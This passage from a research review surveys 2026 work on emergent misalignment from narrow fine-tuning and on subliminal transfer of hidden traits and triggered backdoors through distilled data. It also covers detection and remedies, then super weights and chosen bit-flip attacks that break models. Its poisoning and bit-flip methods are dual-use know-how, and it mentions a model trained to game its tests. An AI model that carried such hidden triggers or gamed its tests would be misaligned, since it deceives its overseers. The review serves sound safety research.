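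Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied the training process instead and found that models with lower loss on the narrow data were usually more misaligned elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under many learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice better than another yet stayed better aligned. The largest alignment advantage they found for such a run was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 test questions. They varied only the schedule, so a different training objective might still let a model learn the advice with less misalignment elsewhere.

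The same researchers could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions from the questions' activations before fine-tuning. Some of this may only reflect which questions leave room for a harmful answer. The researchers also fine-tuned on human-written chemistry answers, partly because text from another model can carry hidden traits. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some.

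These findings are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. A model could already represent reckless authors before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning could make the model use that representation more on prompts that resemble the new data. One could test this by repeating Nadaf's removal on models trained on code and checking whether misalignment falls equally on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data and prompts that don't.

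### Which bad examples matter

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) asked whether every bad example contributes equally to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. As a result, about 45 per cent of its answers to 44 broader questions were misaligned. They estimated an influence score for each example. One version of the score compares two gradients. The first shows which weight changes would make misaligned answers more likely, and the second shows which changes training on the example would make. If the gradients point the same way, the example should promote misalignment.

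They checked the influence scores by retraining on small subsets of the data. The most influential 5 per cent of the examples, about 295 of them, led to misalignment of up to 60 per cent, while the least influential 5 per cent led to only 20 per cent. A random 5 per cent led to slightly more misalignment than the whole dataset, so training on more than a few hundred examples added nothing.

This redundancy also explains why removing the worst examples helps so little. Removing the most influential 20 per cent lowered the rate only from 45 to 40 per cent, because thousands of bad examples remained. Removing the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent.

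Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but neither trait predicted the effect as well as the scores did. Part of the difference may be that some examples teach the narrow task better. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice on their own topic in just under 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 95 per cent for models trained on the full data. Scores from one model generally worked less well for filtering another model's data, and for career and education advice, two models' scores were sometimes negatively correlated.

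### One rate or eight behaviours

Most of these studies test models on a short list of open questions and report the share of misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Even whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted as misaligned made a difference. Nadaf's work may explain why, because the judge there used only about ten different scores, so a great many answers can have the same score.

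With so few questions, their exact wording also matters. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the eight original questions by adding random tokens to the end, then averaged the harm scores of 30 answers per version. The spread between versions was 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest average, chance probably doesn't explain all of it, though it could explain 40 to 50 points when most answers score near 0 or 100.

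Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, called EMERGE, which uses 3,202 items to measure eight behaviours separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. For each behaviour, they calculated

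shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now bad. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Coherence is the change in the share of answers that made sense, in percentage points.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 | −23.0 |
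| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.223 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.116 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.173 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.1 |

Model size doesn't predict the result, and the two newest models changed least. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual design. The deception figures make the change look larger than it is, because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46 to 70 per cent of those items before fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B's shift of 0.425 is therefore a rise of roughly 13 to 23 points. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on ability tests, which may explain some of its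 score.

The single rate tracks the overall amount of change fairly well (its correlation with the average shift was 0.84), but it gives little indication of which behaviour changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what would be expected by chance. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

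Lost refusals may account for some of the misalignment EMERGE reports, because four of its behaviours, including dangerous content, use prompts for which refusing is a good answer. The controls trained on good answers don't rule this out, since training on bad answers might weaken refusals even if training on good ones doesn't. But average refusal rates changed by at most 6 points, which suggests that lost refusals explain only a small part of the result.

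### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to remove the bad data before training, if a developer can recognise it. When Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, an existing harmfulness classifier rated almost every bad example as more harmful than the good ones. Subtle flaws in code would probably be harder to spot.

Developers who want to keep the narrow behaviour, or who can't sort the data, can label the data instead, as in the security-course control. A related method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour is weaker evidence of the model's usual character. Nadaf found that such a label weakened the push towards misalignment at the first training step, but did not track this effect to the end of training.

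Other methods change the training itself. One penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from the original model's, and another mixes in harmless examples chosen to counteract the effect. Both reduce broad misalignment, but Paulo and colleagues cite a comparison of several such methods, none of which fully kept the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad misalignment.

Removing the persona directions during training had the same drawback, which was that the model lost the bad advice it was being trained to give. A company that never wanted that advice would worry more about side effects on useful skills. In Nadaf's experiments, a model fine-tuned on harmless data with the same directions removed still appeared to learn its task, but the score used there mostly measures alignment, and Nadaf did not test general ability. A milder method, which restricted where fine-tuning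 could change the weights, reduced misalignment slightly and made the model much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

Small differences in method can reverse the result. Nadaf cites an experiment in which researchers pushed a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing that direction. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent, perhaps because training compensated for the push.

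Repairs made after training have worked less well. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the directions out of the weights, and none removed the misalignment. After one edit, adding the directions back to the activations caused misaligned behaviour as easily as before. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which treated models passed the standard questions but became misaligned again when the prompt contained a suitable cue. Developers testing a repair should therefore include prompts that resemble the original bad data.

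## Hidden traits in training data that looks harmless

A careful reader could have spotted the bad medical or financial advice in the previous section before anyone trained a model on it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. This matters because developers often train one model on text written by another, a practice called distillation.

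### From a love of owls to a list of numbers

Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls, and then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Next, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. Finally, they ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

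According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), students trained this way chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with code and worked maths solutions instead of numbers. When the teacher was a model with emergent misalignment, the students became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

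### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the two models start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem.

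A model with a single output shows why. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by δ. Let J list how fast the output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J · δ, and a training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η(J · δ)J, where η is a small positive number. The movement in the teacher's direction is

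δ · η(J · δ)J = η(J · δ)²

A square is never negative, so the step can't lead away from the teacher, whatever the input. For example, with two weights, J = (2, 1) and δ = (1, 1), the outputs differ by 3, the step is η(6, 3) and the movement along δ is 9η. A different base model with J = (1, −2) would take the step η(3, −6) to raise its output by the same 3, and its movement along δ would be −3η, away from the trait.

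A step in the right direction may still be too small to change behaviour. The theorem also doesn't quite cover the owl experiment, where the teacher has the same weights as the student but an extra instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an account of this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, and that fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the vector while the teacher was writing, the lists lost nearly all their effect on the student. The vector for a given trait also influences the choice of numbers, in ways that differ between models. For example, a vector taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

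*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports one conflicting result, that students imitated a vector only if the researchers had added it directly to the teacher, not if they had instructed the teacher in words. The two teams derived their vectors from different prompts, which may explain the conflict. They agree that the side effects are mostly meaningless. When Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. If transfer depended on meaning, for example if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened it.

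### How strict the limit is

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained three student models on lists of numbers from three teacher models with a preference for owls. For each student-teacher pair, they kept the quarter of the lists that the student's own probabilities linked most strongly to owls, which should have made the preference more likely to transfer. The table shows the percentage of the students' answers that named owls. Without this training, Qwen and Llama name owls about 1 per cent of the time.

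| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

The same-model figures are the highest in every row and column, but a shared base does not guarantee transfer. In a parallel experiment with a misaligned teacher, 45.2 per cent of the Qwen student's answers were misaligned after it was trained on Qwen's numbers, compared with only 0.8 per cent of the Llama student's after it was trained on Llama's.

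With far more data, a little of the trait does pass from one model family to another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Llama model on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none out of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student named them in 57 to 80 per cent.

### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

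Numbers are unusual training data for an assistant, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. A teacher model, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for one animal, paraphrased 1,000 statements on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. An LLM judge discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. The researchers then trained a student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no preferred animal.

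The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. Elephants and wolves gained between 2 and 3 points, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant. A second judge rejected about 2 per cent of the accepted paraphrases, so the first check had missed few obvious errors, but people did not check the paraphrases systematically.

In a second test, the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, such as that they are vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems that contrary content can't block a trait, because insults paraphrased by the neutral teacher didn't lower the preference either. The student named dolphins in 31.8 per cent of answers before training on them and 34.4 per cent after. The insults apparently had no influence on the student's preference, so the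 hidden trait had little to overcome. Gisler and colleagues accept that training on expressed opinions might have counteracted the trait more strongly.

### Transfer between model families

In that study, the teacher and student were copies of the same model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a hidden preference that passes between model families. The teachers answered everyday requests under an instruction to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and the researchers filtered out answers that referred to the target. They tested two teachers, four students and four targets. In nearly every combination, the student trained on the remaining answers named the target as a favourite far more often than a student trained on clean answers did.

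Students from the same model family as the teacher were not clearly more likely to pick up its traits. With data from a Gemma-3 teacher, a Qwen3 student named Reagan in 96 per cent of answers, a Llama student in 74 per cent and a Gemma-4 student in only 6 per cent. For Catholicism, the figures were 12 per cent for Qwen3, 40 per cent for Llama and 38 per cent for Gemma-4.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, including a control that removes a random tenth of the examples. The word-frequency filters and LLM judges caught at most 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, even when a judge knew the target and the method. Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better. The researchers call the reductions marginal, which is fair for GPT-4.1, where mentions of Reagan fell from 80 to 60 per cent. But in GPT-4.1 mini they fell from 78 to 24 per cent, and mentions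 of Catholicism and Stalin also fell by more than half. Mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 per cent, which may be chance, since each figure comes from about 50 questions.

This mechanism probably differs from the one that links owls to numbers. Shuffling the numbers within each list destroyed the owl effect, as Hadley and Gultepe note, while the hidden preference in *Phantom Transfer* survived a complete rewrite by a different model. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all models learn similar associations in pretraining, so slight habits of wording and framing point to the same target in each. One pro-UK answer that the judge did catch listed things people forget to buy for a party, including "bin liners". A paraphrase can change these to trash bags, but the choice of items stays the same. The explanation is incomplete, because the preference usually transferred less when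 the researchers added a vector to a teacher's activations to produce data that praised the target openly.

### Traits that depend on the prompt

Subliminal learning from numbers is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and none for a more complex opinion such as the superiority of AI to humans. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blame the fine-tuning method. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to each table of weights W:

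W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank of the correction, and α sets the correction's size. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. In a Qwen model, transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Their explanation is that, at some ranks, the easiest way to imitate the teacher's digits also changes the model's preferences.

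Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. But in a later study, a Gemma model trained this way did learn a hidden trait, so the effect can occur without LoRA. The trait faded in most runs as training continued.

Nief and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's text. A Qwen student trained and tested under Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of answers. With the system prompt left empty, the same student named them in 12.9 per cent, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. A student trained under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt and 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default prompt.

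The trait can disappear when the system prompt differs from the one used in training, but it is still in the weights, much like a backdoor triggered by the training prompt. A company that uses the same system prompt in training and in its product would see the full effect, but an outside tester using a different one might see nothing.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning nearly disappears when 25 per cent of the data comes from a teacher without the trait. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which cites this result, shows that diluting the data can backfire.

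Researchers had Qwen3-8B write 5,000 number lists under an instruction to answer only in German. Every request for these lists came from a user with the same name, which served as the trigger. A student model trained on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German 72.0 per cent of the time when the name appeared, and never otherwise. Without the clean lists, longer training did not have this effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0 per cent of answers.

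The researchers explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name always occurs together with the task of writing numbers, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. The task is the more prominent feature, so the student links German to that, and the link doesn't show in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Let n_p and n_c be the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and let q run from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison. The share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name is

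L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists explanations based on the task and on the name, respectively, and c is much larger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists give L = 0.03 on their own and L = 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean lists. If q is 0, clean data has no effect. The formula fits the measurements only roughly. For a fixed total of 30,000 lists, it predicts a peak at 50 per cent poisoned, but the measured peak was at 30 per cent.

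Data other than numbers can have the same effect. Training Qwen3-8B on 600 outdated bird names alone had little influence, but when 20,000 modern names were added, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 71.9 per cent of its answers to the named user. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests, as an inoculation prompt instructed. The rate of misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when most of the data consisted of other tasks with a normal prompt.

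The effect requires three conditions. The poisoned examples must have a feature that the clean ones lack, and removing the names reduced German to zero in all nine settings tested. The clean examples must resemble the poisoned ones, since replacing the clean number lists with general instructions also reduced German to zero. There must also be enough poisoned examples, about 500 lists for Qwen3-8B. All the language-model experiments used two small models, almost always with LoRA, so the effect may not occur in pretraining.

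Diluting the poison with clean data works when there is no such feature, because the clean examples then directly contradict the poisoned ones. This also fits *Phantom Transfer*, where the strength of a preference without a trigger depended on the share of poisoned examples. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the data was always mostly clean, so the contrast was presumably there from the start and more clean text added little. Even in the German experiment, the trait weakened once there was so much clean data that the average training batch held less than one poisoned example.

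### Reading the data, tracing its source, examining the model

Cloud and colleagues showed the number lists to LLM judges, and none could identify the trait. A possible reason is that each number is only weak evidence of which model wrote it. Suppose an owl-loving teacher writes an even number 52 per cent of the time and a neutral model 50 per cent. An even number is then only 1.04 times as likely to come from the owl-loving teacher. It takes about 22,500 of the teacher's numbers for the average logarithm of these ratios to be three standard errors above zero. No single list is that long, but a dataset of 10,000 lists contains more than enough numbers.

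Liu and colleagues prove that this average can't be negative for data from a biased teacher, and is positive whenever the bias changes the teacher's output. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) uses a similar comparison to screen whole datasets before training. The tester must name the suspected bias in advance and have the model that wrote the data, because scoring with a model from another family produces false alarms. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that models without post-training can detect some hidden signals that an assistant misses when asked to look for them. A developer could also train a trial model on a suspicious batch, but that test would not have flagged Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 lists.

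Tracing a dataset's source avoids having to find a signal in its text. Gisler and colleagues propose recording which model wrote each dataset and testing that model for unwanted traits. This would catch a teacher that openly prefers owls, but not one that shows the preference only when a trigger is present. It also fails if the supplier gives a false origin. The results of *Phantom Transfer* show that checking only that teacher and student have different base models is not enough either. Clarke and colleagues add that tags or templates identifying a source could themselves act as triggers. They suggest standardising them before mixing datasets, but have not tested this.

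The last chance to find a trait is to test the trained model. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was. An LLM judge flagged every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also 30 per cent of the evaluations of a clean model. An automated auditing program hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, and direct questions worked much less well when the preference needed a trigger. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can also strengthen a trait other than the teacher's, so testers who ask only about the teacher's trait may miss the change.

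Egan and colleagues developed a method for finding a hidden trait that nobody has identified. One teacher model generates datasets for several tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each and compare how the weights change. A useful skill should matter more for some tasks than others, but a hidden trait should appear to about the same degree in all of them. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 5, 1 and 9 along a direction for some skill, and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the direction for the trait. The skill has the larger mean, but dividing each mean by its variance gives about 0.5 for the skill and 150 for the trait. Amplifying the direction the method finds makes the model bring up the trait unprompted, so a person can recognise it.

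The method recovered animal preferences without labels, but it needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, and it returns a direction even when there is no trait. For traits tied to particular words in a model's vocabulary, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a detector that was almost perfect in the setting tested. The paper offers no comparable tool for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and relies instead on governance and records of where the data came from.

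## Does damage to the weights break a model or get absorbed?

Researchers have also damaged the weights of trained models directly, and their results seem to contradict each other. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA-2 absorbed some damage but broke under other damage. Setting a random 3 per cent of the smaller version's weights to zero raised its perplexity on Spanish text only from 17.1 to 19.0, while zeroing the 3 per cent estimated to matter most raised it to about 52,000. In the larger, 13-billion-parameter version, resetting a single parameter raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224.

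### One weight and one very large activation

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) coined the term "super weight" in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* after setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
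| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the super weight, large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

Super weights sit in the table of weights with which an MLP block writes its result into the running sum. Each number that the block writes is a sum of thousands of products, each of them an input times a weight:

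y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_Hw_H

Usually no single product dominates y. In an early layer of Llama-7B, however, the super weight multiplies an input that is already unusually large, and their product makes up nearly all of y. This produces a very large activation. Because each later layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, the activation stays the same size through the rest of the model. It appears in the same place whatever the prompt.

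Later layers were trained with this constant present, so they can come to depend on it. Layer normalisation is one plausible cause of this dependence, though Yu and colleagues did not test it. Suppose one of 4,096 activations is 1,000 and the others are around 1. Layer normalisation divides them all by a number proportional to their length as a vector, here about 1,002. Removing the super weight shrank the large activation by 75 per cent. The same reduction in this example would cut the length to about 258, so the next layer would receive every other activation at almost four times its usual size.

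The damaged model favours common words that carry little meaning. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0 per cent.

The large activation explains only part of the harm. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation to its normal size, they recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the recovered score matches the undamaged model's to the hundredth of a point, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the recovery was about 31 per cent. The super weight acts on every token, but the repair restored the activation only where it is very large.

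*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) traces very large activations to the input direction that a whole module amplifies most. The two accounts are compatible if the super weight causes the module to amplify that direction so strongly.

The single number that Zhang and colleagues reset in LLaMA-2 is a scale factor that an early normalisation step applies to one activation, so it lies outside the MLP blocks. But in both sizes of LLaMA-2, the super weight that Yu and colleagues list writes to an entry of the running sum that Zhang and colleagues had identified as critical.

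### Absent super weights or the wrong weights?

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon published a replication in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed one to six known super weights in each of five models. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, mostly with four options.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
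| OLMo-1B | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and even more in OLMo-7B, yet OLMo-7B answered most of the science questions correctly. The researchers point out that the model only has to give the correct answer a lower perplexity than the other three options. If the damage makes all four answers a thousand times less probable, their order and the score stay the same. They also zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B, which may have preserved some of its accuracy.

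These rises can't reliably be compared with the one in Llama-7B, because the two teams probably calculated perplexity differently. For the undamaged OLMo-1B, Yu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 10.12, while the replication team measured 13.09.

The researchers had no list of super weights for five other models, so they zeroed the two largest weights they found in each. Perplexity and accuracy barely changed in all five. The researchers conclude that the effect "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

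That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. More likely, the researchers removed the wrong weights. The super weight in Llama-7B isn't the model's largest weight, and removing thousands of other large weights did little harm, so choosing by size would probably have missed it too. One of the five unaffected models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which collapsed. To show that the five models have no super weights, the researchers would have to look for them by their effect on activations, as Yu and colleagues did.

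The replication also tested whether super weights can be trained on their own. When the researchers trained only 100 weights that they counted as super weights, OLMo-1B's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to 25.3 per cent. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of table raised it to 64.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the collapse to super weights' special role, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so most of the 100 were probably just large weights. Yu and colleagues also found that making a super weight somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy, so a moderate change to one doesn't by itself break the model.

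### What a flipped bit does to a number

Setting a weight to zero removes it, but a hardware fault gives it a new value. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of one bit for the sign, eight for a whole number E between 0 and 255, and 23 for a fraction f. For ordinary numbers, the value is

± (1 + f) × 2^(E − 127)

Changing the top bit of E from 0 to 1 adds 128 to E, which multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For 0.5, the flip raises E from 126 to 254, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

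Numbers from 1 up to 2 are an exception. Their E is 127, which the flip turns into 255, and the format reserves 255 for infinity and for "not a number", an error value. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the result for its example, 1.5, as about 3.1 × 10³⁸, but that flip produces "not a number". Any sum or product that includes it is also "not a number", so the error can spread through the whole calculation. At 2 and above, the top bit is already 1, and flipping it makes the number almost zero.

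Nearly all weights are small enough for the first case to apply. The largest weight the Amazon researchers found in OLMo-1B was 0.83.

The effect of a flip depends on the format in which the computer keeps the weights.

| Format | Bits for E | 0.5 after its top exponent bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 8 of 32 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 8 of 16 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 of 16 | 32,768 |
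| 8-bit integer | none | no exponent; a flip moves a value by at most half the range |

Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that models recovered best from bit flips in integers, followed by float16, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. The last two formats have the same range, but the exponent takes up half of the bits in bfloat16 and a quarter in the 32-bit format, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit an exponent bit in bfloat16.

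### Random errors

*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists radiation, heat, ageing chips and low supply voltage as causes of memory errors. Lowering the voltage saves power but makes errors more frequent.

Huang and colleagues simulated such errors in three float16 models with up to 8.5 billion parameters. In each run they flipped one random bit in either a weight or an activation, with ten runs for every question in 13 tests. Averaged over the three models, the largest drop was 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 5.01 on tests where the model writes out a solution. Errors are rarer on real hardware, where most runs would contain none.

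Most of this loss may come from a single bit position. On a yes-or-no test called BoolQ, the smallest model scored 84.0 per cent without errors and 62.8 per cent when the researchers flipped the top exponent bit of an activation. One random flip in 16 hits that position. If the other 15 did no harm at all, the average loss would be a sixteenth of 21.2, or 1.3 points. The measured average for random flips at the same stage was also 1.3. (Flips in some other positions gave scores above 84.0, so the data for single positions must be noisy.)

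A model can therefore tolerate most random errors and still fail once there are enough of them. A model with 7 billion weights in a 16-bit format occupies 112 billion bits. An error rate of one bit in a billion would flip 112 bits, about seven of them top exponent bits. That would fit the collapses reported in *SANAI*. Two flips in the same weight were also worse than one. In the smallest model, they lowered average accuracy over the 13 tests by 3.6 points, compared with 1.6 for one flip.

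Some newer models split their MLP blocks into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token, so an error in an unused expert has no effect. In one such model, a flipped weight lowered the score on a science test by 0.7 points, about half the drop in a smaller related model without experts. But errors in the part that chooses the experts can do severe damage, although it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are also pivotal.

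Because the harm is concentrated, partial protection can add little delay. Huang and colleagues had a model generate its first token twice and start again if the two differed. This caught 82 per cent of the harmful errors and delayed the first token by 3.4 per cent. But they tested it on errors in activations, which vanish after one calculation. A flipped weight stays flipped, so the model would probably produce the same wrong token both times.

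### One chosen flip

A bit flip that makes a weight extremely large is easy to detect, because no normal weight is that large. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) therefore looked for harmful flips that keep a weight within the normal range of its layer. They had full access to seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In bfloat16, flipping one chosen bit lowered each model's MMLU accuracy to zero, from starting scores between 53 and 77 per cent.

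These are the best results from three runs, on only 100 questions, but a fall to zero is too large to be chance. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so ignorance alone would not explain a zero. The models had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form, as they would if they wrote gibberish. When the researchers could change only weights stored as 8-bit integers, one flip was still enough for six of the seven models on this test, and Gemma3-12B needed five.

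Guo and colleagues found 52 single-bit flips in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could each push its MMLU score below chance. The model has about 128 billion bits, so a random flip has about a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of hitting one of those 52, though there may be many more that they didn't find. Harmful flips are this rare only among those that keep the weight in its normal range. Flipping a top exponent bit can also do great harm, and those bits are common.

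Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is one of the five models in which removing the two largest weights had no effect. But it clearly has critical weights, which is another reason to doubt that the replication removed the right ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because giving a weight a new value can cause harm that removing it would not.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* reports an average accuracy of 5.2 per cent for one group of chosen bit flips and 57.3 per cent for random ones. The greater damage from chosen flips fits the other evidence. The paper's more dramatic claim, that a single flip can make a model write malicious replies to ordinary questions, needs independent confirmation.

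Some damage doesn't lower accuracy much. Lin and colleagues made small changes to the part of a model that chooses its experts, and its answers became up to 87 times as long while largely keeping their meaning. A standard accuracy test could miss this, but customers who pay by the token would be charged more.

Huang and colleagues simulated their flips in software, but whether an attacker could flip a chosen bit in practice depends on the hardware. Repeatedly accessing memory cells can disturb their neighbours, and Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration of this on graphics processors, the chips that usually run language models. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* also mentions successful flips in the memory of Nvidia graphics processors, which made a traffic-monitoring system raise false alarms. The same paper reports an attack on a language model in which repeated memory accesses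 flipped a chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and cut the model's accuracy from 73.5 per cent to zero. That result also needs independent confirmation. An attacker would need to run a program on the same hardware as the model and hit one particular bit, which is harder than causing a random error. Error-correcting memory can often repair a single flipped bit, but Huang and colleagues note that not every graphics processor has full protection.

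### Missing layers and self-repair

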